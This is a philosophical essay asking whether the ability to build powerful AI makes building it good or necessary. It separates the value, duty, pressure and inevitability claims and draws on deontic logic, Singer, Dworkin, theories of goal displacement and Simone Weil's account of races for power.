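# Does the power to build something make building it good? The technological imperative and the race for powerful AI

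## What the technological imperative says

The technological imperative is the idea that because people can do something by technical means, they ought to do it, must do it or will do it anyway. Jacques Soustelle, a French anthropologist and politician, said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, quotes the remark in *The Technological Society*. The meaning of "necessary" is unclear here. Soustelle may have meant that a country able to build the bomb had a duty to build it, that a country with armed rivals could not safely go without it, or that once physicists knew how to build it, somebody was bound to do so. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

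People now make much the same argument about artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The companies closest to building it are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. (A model is the finished program, and training is the long, expensive computation that produces it.) If the head of such a company says that superintelligence is possible and the company must therefore build it, "must" is as unclear as Soustelle's "necessary".

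### Four claims under one name

The *value claim* is that using a new capability is good because we have it. Someone who calls superintelligence worth building as a feat of engineering, whatever anyone then does with it, is making this claim. The *duty claim* is that we ought to use a new capability because we have it. It implies that a developer who knew how to build superintelligence and held back would be doing wrong. The *pressure claim* is that rivals or circumstances leave an actor no real choice but to use a capability. A developer makes this claim by saying "if we stop, our competitors will finish first, so we can't stop." The *inevitability claim* is that people will sooner or later build whatever they can, no matter who objects. A forecaster makes this claim by predicting that superintelligence will arrive whatever any one company or government decides.

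The word "because" matters in the value and duty claims. Someone who wants superintelligence because it might cure diseases has given a reason other than our ability to build it, and the strength of that argument depends on how likely the cures are. The value claim is stranger, since it treats the mere fact that we can build it as the reason.

None of the four claims entails any other. For example, someone could think it would be splendid for engineers to build a mile-high tower purely to show what they can do. That person would accept the value claim but could still reject the other three, thinking that nobody has a duty to pay for the tower, that no city is under any pressure to have one, and that it will never be built.

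A claim that something is inevitable can also be true on its own. For example, somebody in a very large city will almost certainly commit a murder next year, but nobody concludes from this that murder is good, that anyone ought to commit one or that the murderer had no choice.

Competitive pressure can lead two hostile states to each build a weapon that both would rather live without. Each may be right that it cannot safely stop alone. The weapon still leaves both worse off, and it was not inevitable, because a treaty that each could verify might have prevented it. Each government may also have had a duty to build the weapon to protect its citizens, but that duty would come from the citizens' need for protection, not from the government's ability to build it.

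Duty and value are more closely related. Some people believe that a person can have a duty to do something that is in no way good, although a critic might doubt it. For example, someone who believes that leaving a talent idle is a sin thinks its owner ought to use it whether or not any good comes of the work, and knows that many people never do.

The claims also need different evidence. A forecast can't settle whether something is worth having or whether anyone owes it to others to build it. The inevitability claim is itself a forecast, so historical evidence can count against it. The pressure claim is only partly factual. Evidence can show whether rivals are building something, but whether an actor has "no real choice" depends on what it refuses to give up. A company that would lose its lead by stopping does have a choice, though one it dislikes. People switch between these claims in argument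 without noticing. For example, a builder who is asked whether a machine would be good to have may reply that it is coming anyway, which doesn't answer the question even if it is true.

### Özbekhan's formula and Fromm's principle

The formula "'can' implies 'ought'" is the subtitle of *The triumph of technology* (1967), a paper by Hasan Özbekhan, a Turkish-American systems scientist and planner. The System Development Corporation, a Santa Monica company that wrote software for American air defence, issued the paper. It also appears in *Planning for diversity and choice* (1968), which Stanford Anderson edited from the record of an October 1966 conference at Dedham, Massachusetts. Most of the conference's sponsors were bodies concerned with architecture, including the architecture department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and other papers dealt with leisure, obsolescence and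 social statistics. So the formula began in a discussion of how to plan the places people would live in, though it is now usually mentioned alongside weapons laboratories.

Planning theorists of the time saw their work as moving in order from ends, which people want for their own sake, to means, which people want for what they bring about. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the American political scientist Edward Banfield describes a planner who clarifies the ends before designing any course of action. These ends include things people are actively seeking and things they already enjoy and would not willingly lose. A planner who forgets the second kind is like Banfield's man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. When ends conflict, the planner has to work out how much each is worth in the circumstances.

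Özbekhan complained that planners had let feasibility replace this choice of goals, so that what technology allowed them to do decided what was worth doing. The abstract of *The Triumph of Technology* describes the title as "almost a riddle" and ties it to a situation in which people see technology as triumphant, the late result of forces that Galileo helped to set in motion. Özbekhan proposed what he called normative planning, in which planners first establish norms and then assess feasibility against them. This would free policy from "expediency" and judge it by its "relevance". He was accusing his own profession of stepping from "can" to "ought", probably in most cases without putting it into words, and was not recommending the step himself.

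The wording reverses a principle that philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Brennan and Southwood (2007) state it in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* as the claim that a person ought to do something in given circumstances only if they can do it in those circumstances. The planners Özbekhan criticised treated ability as the source of a duty rather than a condition of having one.

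Erich Fromm, the German-American psychoanalyst and social critic, took the idea to a wider public in *The Revolution of Hope*, published in 1968 (Kirkus Reviews, 1968). Fromm argued that two principles govern the present technological system. Biancoli (1988), in *Erich Fromm and Technology*, paraphrases the first as saying that people must make whatever is technologically possible, and the second as saying that they must maximise efficiency and production. Biancoli calls both principles foreign to human needs and adds that a technical possibility that serves no human interest can only be hostile. An organisation that follows both principles can choose its projects because they are possible and judge them by their efficiency, without ever asking what the product is for.

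Fromm had widened the charge from the planning office to industrial society as a whole. In a passage that McLuhan (1968) quotes in a review, the book describes a crossroads. One road leads to nuclear war or, short of that, to a fully mechanised society in which each person is "a helpless cog", and the other leads to a society that uses technique to serve well-being. Fromm wrote more bluntly in *Political Radicalism in the United States and Its Critique*, a text he intended for the book's third chapter but left out, that industrial society produces "many useful things, and to the same degree many useless people".

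Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, thought Fromm's picture of people as cogs in a machine was badly out of date. In McLuhan's view, electric information had replaced machinery as the environment people live in, and Fromm was still unknowingly thinking in nineteenth-century images. That may be a fair criticism of the cog image, but it doesn't refute the principle that something ought to be done because it is possible, which people can apply to software as easily as to a steam engine.

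### Ought, must and will

Daniel Chandler, a British media theorist, later sorted the meanings of the imperative by their verbs. In his readings, if an action is technically possible, people morally *ought* to take it, *must* take it as an operational requirement, or *will* take it in time. His "ought" covers both the value claim and the duty claim, which the mile-high tower example separates, and his "will" is the inevitability claim. "Must" is harder to place, because an operational requirement differs from pressure from a rival.

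The American political theorist Langdon Winner uses the phrase "technological imperative" only in this operational sense. His basic idea in *Autonomous Technology* is that "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". A car is of little use without factories, repair shops, fuel supplies and highways. When surgeons learned to transplant hearts, they created a shortage of donor hearts, which nobody had needed before. Winner reasons that if you want X and have chosen a means to X, you must supply everything the means needs in order to work, including the means to the means. Otherwise the device will do nothing, or do the wrong thing.

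This "must" applies only to people who have already chosen. A country that has decided on cars has to build roads, but the need for roads is no reason to decide on cars. Likewise, a frontier developer that has decided to train a larger model needs chips, buildings and electricity, but that need doesn't show that it should train the model. Still, these requirements accumulate, and once a country has built a large system such as nuclear power, along with everything else that depends on it, giving it up can look too expensive to consider, though a government with enough political will can do it. An operational requirement has then become one of the circumstances that the pressure claim is about.

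The word "will" usually rests on technological determinism, the view that technology follows a fixed course of its own and that society has to adapt to it. This view often combines two ideas about the course. The first is that techniques improve over time, and the second is that they improve along a single track without branches, each stage making the next possible. The improvement is no evidence for the single track, since techniques might have improved in some other direction, though both ideas seem obvious when we look back over the history of any familiar machine. Some writers unfortunately use "technological determinism" and "technological imperative" as synonyms. Determinism is a theory about what causes what, so a determinist can consistently think the whole course is a disaster and feel no duty to help it along.

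*Autonomous Technology* gives a more interesting explanation of why technical change looks unstoppable, one that doesn't assume technology follows a fixed path. Winner argues that people know a new technology always does more than its makers intended. They count on this, hoping for good side effects and accepting the bad ones as necessary evils. Nobody could have predicted some of the bad ones, but others, such as the growing noise of cities, were easy enough to foresee and limit, and nobody limited them. Anyone who wants to know the results in advance, or to hold a technology back until they are clearer, is treated harshly as an enemy of progress. Winner calls the outcome "a voluntary determinism".

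If Winner is right, at least some of what people take for inevitability is their ongoing decision not to ask where technology is going. A long record of technologies that went ahead without restraint would then be weak evidence that nobody could have restrained them, since it would be equally good evidence that hardly anybody tried.

### What "doing it" can mean

Whether the claim is that people ought to, must or will do what they can, it could refer to at least four separate acts: finding out how to make a thing, building it, using it privately and releasing it. People can stop after any of these. With superintelligence, researchers might work out a method on paper and in small experiments. A developer might then train the full model. It might run the model only inside the company, to write software or do research, and tell no outsider. Or it might release the model, by selling access over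 the internet or by publishing the weights, the numbers set by training, which let anyone with enough computers run the model.

Some of these acts are easier to undo than others. A company that sells access to a model can switch the service off, and it can delete a model it has never released. It cannot recall weights that others have copied. Researchers cannot unlearn a method, though they can keep it secret for a while. A company that keeps a powerful system for its own use may be exposing other people to risks they have not heard of. Such private use is the easiest of the four acts to overlook, because from outside it looks like restraint.

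The plausibility of each of the four claims depends on the act. The value claim is most attractive for discovery, since many people prize knowledge for its own sake. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" describes the appeal of a problem with a beautiful solution. It would be odd to feel the same about releasing something. Pressure also depends on the act. A rival's secret progress may push a developer to build faster, but it gives the developer no reason to publish. The inevitability claim looks strongest for discovery, because several groups working separately can find the same method, and weaker for release, which requires someone who has the thing to release it. Someone who argues that the method is bound to be discovered, and that a company may therefore sell the finished model, has skipped the decisions to train and run it.

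## Whether "can" ever implies "ought"

Özbekhan's formula reverses Kant's principle that "ought implies can", and the converse of a true implication can be false. For example, everyone who passes an exam has sat it, but some people who sit it fail. Logicians write O(b) for "it is obligatory that b" and ◇b for "it is possible that b", so Kant's principle is O(b) → ◇b, where the arrow means "if ... then". The converse, ◇b → O(b), is the duty claim stated as a general rule that if we can do something, we ought to do it.

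Kant's principle can only rule duties out. If a doctor can't save a patient, the doctor has no duty to save them. If the doctor can, whether there is a duty depends on other facts, such as whether the patient has refused treatment.

Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, examines the passages where Kant uses this principle and cites another where Kant denies that we should work out people's ethical duties from their ability to fulfil them. Stern distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the weak reading, nobody has an obligation to do what they can't do, though the act might still be right. On the strong reading, nothing is right unless human beings can do it. James Griffin used the strong reading against utilitarianism, arguing that people can neither work out nor act on what it demands. Stern defends only the weak reading, because the best argument for the principle is that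 we shouldn't blame people for what they can't control. That argument excuses the person without showing that the act wasn't right. *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can* rejects Stern's account of Kant along with several others. Whoever is right about Kant, both readings allow ability to limit our duties but don't imply that we have a duty to do something because we can.

Even the principle that "ought" implies "can" has apparent counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* describes someone who owes $10 tonight and has just gambled away their last dime. They can't pay but still seem obligated to. One reply is that we judge the gambler by what they could have done before losing the money. By the same reasoning, a company that has published a model's weights and can't recall them may still be at fault, because it could have kept them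 private.

### How the converse contradicts itself

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission. The version logicians study most, standard deontic logic, adds the symbol O, for obligation, to ordinary logic, along with a few rules for using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the rules in terms of the ways the world could go. Some of these possible worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, forbidden if it happens in none, and optional if it happens in some but not others.

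The logic assumes there is always at least one acceptable world, so an act and its omission can't both be obligatory, since both would have to happen in that world. In symbols, O(b) → ¬O(¬b), where ¬ means "not". Let b be "the company builds the machine", and suppose the company is able to build it and able not to.

1. The company can build: ◇b.
2. The company can refrain from building: ◇¬b.
3. By the converse rule and step 1, the company ought to build: O(b).
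4. By the converse rule and step 2, the company ought not to build: O(¬b).
5. By the rule against conflicts and step 3, it is false that the company ought not to build: ¬O(¬b).

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The only doubtful premise is step 2, since people can't always refrain: somebody who has fallen off a roof can't refrain from landing. But building a powerful machine takes many people, a lot of money and usually years of work, and the people building it can stop. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined refraining as being able to do something and not doing it. By that definition, only a country that can build an atomic bomb can refrain from building one.

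If "can" implied "ought", anyone able to either whistle or keep quiet would have a duty to do both, and no act that a person is free to do or leave undone would be optional.

A defender of "can implies ought" could give up the rule that duties never conflict. Some logicians allow conflicting duties, for instance when a person has promised to be in two places at once. But "can implies ought" would create a conflict every time anyone had a choice. Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" would also bring the contradiction back if duties combine. A duty to build and a duty not to build would then add up to a duty to do both, so doing both would have to be possible, which it isn't. The defender could also deny that duties combine. The rule would then be consistent, but it would require the company both to build and not to build, which wouldn't help it decide.

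### Weaker versions of the rule

Perhaps the duty claim is only about doing things, and refraining doesn't count as using a capability. Step 4 then no longer follows. However, many things that people can do exclude each other. A developer with one data centre might be able to train either of two models on it this winter but not both, and the claim would still oblige it to train each. The claim would also oblige people both to do things and to undo them, since a company that can run a model can usually delete it, and an engineer who can build a dam can probably blow it up. Worse, it would oblige a chemist who could poison a reservoir to do so.

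"Can implies may" is weaker than "can implies ought" and avoids the contradiction of obliging someone both to build and not to build, since a person may be free to do either. It is still false, because most adults can commit murder but are not permitted to. Even if it were true, it wouldn't oblige anyone to build anything.

A more plausible version is that our ability to do something gives us some reason to do it, which other reasons can outweigh. This is close to the value claim, that using a capability is good because we have it. If "good" means "better than not using it", the contradiction returns, because we can also refrain, so building would be better than refraining and refraining better than building. If "good" means "good in some way", there is no contradiction, but our ability to refrain also gives us a reason to refrain, and the two reasons seem to cancel out.

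The defender therefore has to explain why the ability to build counts for more than the ability to hold back. They might answer that building displays human skill or adds to our knowledge. Those are respectable reasons, and probably what many engineers have in mind when they admire a difficult machine. But they are reasons to value skill and knowledge, and they would favour some feasible projects much more than others. Feasibility alone can't favour one of these projects over another, because they are all feasible.

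### The missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs and then suddenly start saying what ought to be, without explaining how the second kind of statement followed from the first. "We can build superintelligence" and "we can poison the reservoir" are both statements of fact. Neither implies anything about what we ought to do unless we add a premise about what is good or what people owe each other.

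Philosophers still argue about whether a fact can ever entail an "ought" by itself. John Searle thought it could. He argued that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, Jones ought to pay, because making a promise is by definition taking on an obligation. But even if Searle is right, the obligation comes from the promise, and Jones wouldn't owe Smith anything merely by having five dollars. An "ought" can also depend on a goal. A poisoner whose victim has survived might think "I ought to have used more poison", which is correct given the poisoner's goal but isn't a moral duty.

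Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, supplied the missing premise in an argument that does lead from ability to duty. Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. He assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad. He then proposes that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A sacrifice is comparable if it means causing something about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a good that matters about as much. People in rich countries can prevent some of these deaths by giving up things that matter far less, such as new clothes they don't need, so they ought to.

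This is valid, and ability is one of its premises, but the duty comes from the badness of the deaths. In Singer's best-known example, a person walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and ought to wade in, though it will muddy their clothes. If there were an old boot in the pond instead of a child, the walker would be just as able to wade in but would have no duty to. If the child were there but the walker couldn't move, there would also be no duty, as Kant's principle implies. Singer's principle also avoids the contradiction, because wading in would save the child and staying on the bank wouldn't.

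Singer's comparison of refugee aid with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, illustrates the same point with a real technology. Britain had given £14.75 million to the refugees, while estimates of its share of Concorde's development cost had reached £440 million. Keeping all the refugees alive for a year would have cost about £464 million. Britain could have spent its money on either, so a rule that we ought to do what we can would have given no reason to choose one over the other. Singer's principle gives a reason to choose the refugees, because it is based on comparing what the money would achieve.

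There is some truth here for the technological imperative to borrow. Singer argues that fast communication and transport have changed our moral situation, since we can now help a stranger in Bengal almost as effectively as a neighbour. So new technology can bring new duties, by letting us prevent harms that we could once only regret. (The philosopher Hans Jonas also connected power with responsibility, but a responsibility for how we use a power isn't a duty to use it.)

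To derive a duty to build superintelligence from Singer's principle, a developer would have to say what harm it would prevent and why building it wouldn't risk anything comparably bad. The obvious harm is deaths from diseases that superintelligence might cure, and delay could allow a very large number of them. But the same principle implies that if a company could prevent a catastrophe by holding back, and would lose only money and prestige, it ought to hold back.

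Many people think Singer's principle is too demanding. They would say that giving most of one's spare money to strangers is admirable but keeping it isn't wrong. If they are right, even a great good isn't always enough to create a duty. Singer also offers a more modest version, in which we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This version is harder to object to, but it would give a developer a duty to build superintelligence only if building it put nothing morally significant at risk, which seems very unlikely.

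### Whether it is good to have the option

Someone could give up the idea that we ought to use our powers and still think it good to have them. Suppose a person can choose between options worth 3 and 7, and takes the 7. Adding an option worth 2 changes nothing, while adding one worth 10 lets them gain 3. A set of options is worth as much as its best option, and adding to the set can't make that option worse. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of Pomona College course notes, states the argument that an extra option can't leave you worse off because you needn't take it. Standard microeconomics is committed to the same view, according to notes for another Pomona class.

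We also can't foresee everything we will want or need. It makes sense to save some money without knowing what we will spend it on, and a society might want to know how to make a vaccine for a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

Some liberals go further and hold that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. On that view, each new power would have some value even if nobody ever used it. Gustafsson (2020) casts doubt on this in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, arguing that such a value would have to meet five conditions that lead to a paradox.

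The argument that extra options can't hurt assumes a perfectly rational chooser who judges every option correctly, uses no time or effort in choosing and has nobody else to worry about. It also assumes that the old options remain available and unchanged. In *Is more choice better than less?* (1982, later a book chapter in 1988), the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin denied that more choice is always better. The objections to the argument deny one or another of these assumptions.

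Choosing takes time and information. The online essay *harmful options* points out that picking the best of 64 dishes on a menu takes six bits of information (the answers to six yes-or-no questions), while picking the best of four takes two. So a diner who knows little may do better with the shorter menu. This is probably the weakest objection, at least for ordinary choices. When psychologists pooled 50 studies of whether people suffer from having too many options, the average effect was almost zero.

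A new option can also change the old ones. Before doctors could test for Down's syndrome during pregnancy, parents who had a child with the condition had not chosen to. Once there was a test and the law allowed abortion, having the child became more a matter of choice, and other people could ask the parents to justify it. Annegarn (2014), in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, applies Dworkin's objections to a technology that is still mostly in the future. If clinics offered to improve embryos, parents who didn't want this would have to decide against it, defend the decision for the rest of their lives and perhaps resist pressure to do what other parents did. They could still have a child in the usual way, but only by turning down the alternative. Because the technology would change their old option as well as add a new one, the argument about the best option doesn't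 apply to them. Annegarn considers only parents who would refuse, and doesn't weigh their burdens against the benefits to those who would accept, so this isn't a case against the technology overall.

The word "lone" matters because a technology rarely gives a new power to only one person. Dworkin raised this point against the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people designing a just society would want the most extensive liberty possible, since nobody has to use a liberty they don't want. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) summarises Dworkin's reply that everyone else gets the liberty too, so I can object to it even if I never use mine. For example, I might prefer that nobody, including me, be allowed to pollute the river.

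Other people may also treat us differently because of what we can do. Robbers have less reason to threaten a shop assistant who can't open the safe. A government close to having a powerful weapon may give a frightened neighbour a reason to attack first, even if the government would never have used it.

### When a dangerous power is worth having

The remaining assumption is that the chooser never makes a mistake. Suppose that a power is worth +5 if its holder uses it well and −100 if they misuse it, and that not having it is worth 0. "Misuse" here includes honest mistakes, and use by a thief or a reckless successor. A perfectly rational and secure holder would never misuse the power, so for them it is worth having. For anyone else, let p be the chance of misuse, and assume for now that the holder is certain to use the power one way or the other. Its expected value, the average result weighted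 by how likely each outcome is, is

5 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 5 − 105p.

This is positive only if p is less than 5/105, or about 4.8%. With a 1% chance of misuse, the power is worth 3.95. With a 10% chance, it is worth −5.5, so a holder who would use the power well nine times out of ten would be better off without it.

The threshold is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. If the harm from misuse were 1,000 instead of 100, the chance of misuse would have to be below about 0.5%. Doubling the benefit to 10 while leaving the harm at 100 would raise the threshold only to about 9.1%. These numbers are invented. For a real technology, people would disagree about all of them, and about whether some harms are too bad to be averaged with benefits at all.

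Hardly ever using the power makes it safer only if misuse becomes rarer along with good use. Suppose the holder has a 20% chance of using it well, a 2% chance of misusing it and a 78% chance of never using it. The expected value is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the power isn't worth having, even though the chance of misuse is well below 4.8%. With these payoffs, good use has to be more than 20 times as likely as misuse for the power to be worth having.

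The condition becomes harder to meet as time passes and as more people hold the power. If the benefit comes only once but the chance of misuse is 1% every year, the total chance passes the threshold in the fifth year. If the benefit is a discovery that helps everyone once, ten holders bring no more good than one. But if each has an independent 1% chance of misusing the power, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. It could be higher still if those who most overestimate the benefits are the most likely to act, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

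## How means come to be treated as ends

Most people who set out to build a machine want something from it, such as a cure, a profit or safety from an enemy. Some years later they may want the machine just as much, even if it is no longer likely to provide any of those things. Sociologists call this *goal displacement*, in which people come to pursue a means, or a measure of success, in place of the end it served. It could explain why the value claim appeals to people even though there is so little argument for it. Someone who still wants a capability but has forgotten why will probably feel that it is simply a good thing to have.

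Most explanations of how means come to be treated as ends involve forgetting or confusion, which clearer thinking might correct. The French philosopher Simone Weil gave an explanation in 1934 that involves neither, and if she was right, the problem is much harder to solve.

### Habit, long chains and rules

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill observes that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it will buy. But money comes before so many of their pleasures that they associate it with pleasure, and eventually some of them want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill adds that this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things money buys fade. According to Mill, people come to want power and fame in the same way.

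Habit can have a similar effect without any pleasure. Mill thought that we start by willing something because we desire it, but once the purpose is habitual, we may desire it only because we will it. An engineer who has worked on the same reactor design for twenty years, and no longer believes that anyone will buy it, might carry on only out of habit.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), emphasized the number of steps between what people do and what they want. A hungry person under an apple tree has one step to take, while a student may study to pass an exam, so as to enter a profession, earn a salary and eventually buy a house somewhere quiet. Simmel thought it sensible to treat the current step as though it were the goal, because people who keep thinking about a distant end tend to do the present task badly. But the longer the chain, the more of their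 lives people spend on the early steps, and some never reach the end or can't remember what it was. Money, which Simmel compared to a bridge that nobody can live on, is the extreme case because it is a means to almost anything and isn't tied to any particular end.

In a large project, different people work on different steps. An engineer trying to make a chip use less electricity doesn't need to know what the data centre is for, and their manager may not know either. In this way, an organisation can lose track of its purpose even though none of its members has forgotten anything.

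The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described the "displacement of goals" in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly. Merton argued that these officials come to treat the rules as absolute and stop seeing them as means to an end. They then can't adapt to cases that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, and the discipline that usually makes the organisation efficient makes it inefficient in those cases.

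Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled under the American flag to a base called Little America. The residence rule presumably existed to test whether applicants were attached to the country, but the officials used it to reject a man who had risked his life on an American expedition.

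Unlike Mill's miser, these officials needn't have grown fond of the rules. They may have thought the ruling absurd but feared the consequences of making an exception. That makes Merton's kind of displacement easier to fix, at least in principle, because an organisation can give somebody the authority to make exceptions.

### Scores, points and tools

A number can replace a goal in much the same way a rule can. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses people with rich, hard-to-state values who enter a setting that offers a simpler version of those values, usually a score. Value capture occurs when the score takes over their decisions. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and is soon thinking only about the daily total. Students can come to care about their grades instead of their education, and researchers about their citation counts.

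Nguyen thinks scores have their uses. An institution can compare people by their scores without knowing much about them, and people can see plainly from their own scores whether things are going well, which they rarely can with values such as health or wisdom. But scores are easy to compare because they leave out most of the detail of anyone's situation. People who adopt a score as their own goal have let someone who didn't have their lives in mind decide what they care about.

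Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. An AI company might train its models to do well on a test only to impress investors, knowing that the score means little. The score would then be unreliable, but no one would have come to value it for its own sake. Conversely, a step counter can be perfectly accurate, and its owner can still come to exercise for the sake of the count.

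Psychologists have used ice cream to test something close to value capture. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied choices that involve a "medium", a token such as points or money that has no value in itself but that people can trade for something they want. In one experiment, according to AcaWiki's online summary of the paper, *Medium maximization*, the researchers let one group of students choose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the six-minute task, as one would expect, since it was shorter and people generally prefer vanilla.

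A separate group could earn 60 points for a six-minute task or 100 points for a seven-minute one. The researchers told these students that they could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla ice cream or 100 points for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same as before, but now more than half of the students chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

The points could only be exchanged for ice cream, yet they raised the share of students choosing the longer task from about a quarter to over half. Different students took part in each version, so nobody was observed changing their mind. But if the two groups had similar tastes, roughly a quarter or more of the students offered points chose the longer task when they would have turned it down if nobody had mentioned points.

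Hsee and colleagues explain this as an illusion of advantage, in which 100 points look much better than 60 even though they buy nothing better. They also describe an illusion of certainty, in which people are sure to get the points and overlook that they might not get the reward the points are for. In a third illusion, of linearity, points rise steadily with effort while the real reward grows more and more slowly. For example, each extra hour might earn ten points, but each ten points would buy less than the ten before.

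The same paper contains three more studies with similar effects, according to AcaWiki. They come from the same team, so they don't count as independent replications, and choosing an ice cream is very different from a government choosing weapons. The students also may not have come to value the points for their own sake. Perhaps they misjudged their options because they assumed that whatever required more points was better, as shoppers sometimes do with prices. Even so, the effect appeared within minutes, so people can lose sight of an end without the years of association that Mill described.

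In all of these cases people can still return to the original end. Langdon Winner thought the end itself could also change, and called this "reverse adaptation". *When means become ends* (Hofmann, 2006) explains it as people adapting their ends to suit the means they have. Suppose a city sets up a department to help people get around and equips it to build roads. When traffic gets worse, its engineers will naturally describe the problem as a shortage of roads, because roads are what they can supply. If the council accepts this description, "helping people get around" has come to mean "building roads", and a proposal to let people live nearer their work will seem unrelated. This is close to Özbekhan's complaint that planners choose their goals by what is feasible.

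Hofmann, a Norwegian medical ethicist, gives several examples of technologies that had no clear use when people developed them. Telephone companies introduced ISDN, a network for carrying speech and data together, but for many years few customers wanted it, until the internet became popular. Companies have also spent millions of dollars looking for medical uses for nuclear magnetic resonance, measurements of the body's electrical impedance and the optical analysis of tissue. Only magnetic resonance has been a success, as the MRI scanner.

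MRI suggests that looking for a use for a technology isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. Doctors wanted to see inside the body long before they had scanners, so the search connected a new means to an old end. Reverse adaptation occurs only when people's idea of what they want changes to fit the tool. That is harder to show, because people will usually say they have just discovered what they wanted all along, and sometimes they will be right.

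### Weil on power

In a 1934 essay, which appears in English in *Oppression and Liberty* (1958), Simone Weil called the substitution of means for ends the essential evil besetting humanity. Her argument is about power.

1. Power is only a means. To have power is to have means of action that go beyond one person's very limited strength.
2. The powerful live off their power, so they have to defend it, both against rivals and against the people they rule.
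3. They can never make it secure.
4. Each of them must therefore keep trying to outdo the others, and nothing sets a limit to how far this goes.
5. People who can never finish securing the means never get as far as considering the end. The pursuit of power takes the place of every end it might have served.

The two struggles in step 2 make each other worse. Rulers strengthen their position at home by winning abroad. But to win abroad they need obedience and sacrifice from their subjects, so they become more oppressive, which makes them need victories even more.

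Weil defends step 3 by comparing people with things. A stone stays where someone puts it, but people can always act for themselves, so those who have been defeated may fight back. Killing them all wouldn't help, since a ruler with no subjects has no power. The instruments of power, which Weil lists as arms, gold, machines and "magical or technical secrets", are also separate from the people who hold them, so others can take them up. In her view, nobody really possesses power, and there is "only a race for power".

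Because the race has no limit, the sacrifices people make for it have none either. Weil's examples are Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter so that the Greek fleet could sail to Troy, and capitalists who, to keep their privileges, go along with wars that may kill their sons. She thought moralists were wrong to complain about self-interest. She wished people did act on it, since a selfish person at least wants a limited number of things. She also cites the Marxist picture of capitalism, in which factories exist mainly to make equipment for more factories, and consumption is a necessary evil that keeps the workers alive. Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, had called this an "aimless merry-go-round". Weil found the picture absurd and true, and thought it applied far beyond capitalism.

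Only the last step of Weil's argument assumes that anyone mistakes the means for the end. A ruler could know that power is only a means, long to stop pursuing it, and still have to continue. She writes that rulers may dream of moderation but can't practise it, "on pain of defeat", except to a very slight extent. She counts Marcus Aurelius among a few almost miraculous exceptions. This is an early and general form of the pressure claim, and it explains why a race can continue even if none of the racers wants its outcome.

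Step 3 is too strong as a claim about all power. Norway and Sweden fought each other for centuries, but they no longer arm against each other. The race between them stopped without either becoming invulnerable, because neither expects the other to attack. So Weil's argument applies where rivals fear and cannot reassure each other.

There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. People have to keep eating all their lives, but they don't forget what food is for. Likewise, a government could arm itself without end and still remember that the weapons were there to protect its citizens. Weil also needs the premise that a race uses up the time and resources that the ends require. She supplies it elsewhere in the essay, where she writes that the struggle for power has left people without even "the leisure for thinking about welfare". A government that spends all it has on weapons leaves its citizens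 with very little besides protection. In practice it no longer pursues its original end, whether or not ministers still mention it.

Weil thought that little of importance changed when scientists and technicians replaced priests as the people with secret knowledge. Albert Einstein was more hopeful about science. In a talk he recorded in 1941 for a scientific conference in London, he said that "perfection of means and confusion of goals" seemed to characterise the age, but he didn't blame science for the confusion. He argued that the scientific method can supply the means to a goal but not the goal itself, so what people get from science depends on what they want. Better science therefore won't clear up confused goals, and it may well make the confusion more dangerous, because a government that doesn't know what it wants can do more damage with bombers than with cavalry.

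Einstein and Weil disagreed about how to keep means from becoming ends. Einstein told the conference that if people sincerely wanted safety, welfare and the free development of everyone's talents, they wouldn't lack the means. Weil would have answered that many people do want these things, but those who sacrifice power to pursue them lose to those who don't. The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how often rivals can agree to stop competing for power.

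### Mathematics in 2026

Einstein also said in the talk that science would never have begun without a passionate striving for clear understanding. In September 2026, many of the world's leading mathematicians accused AI companies of treating the results of that striving as its purpose.

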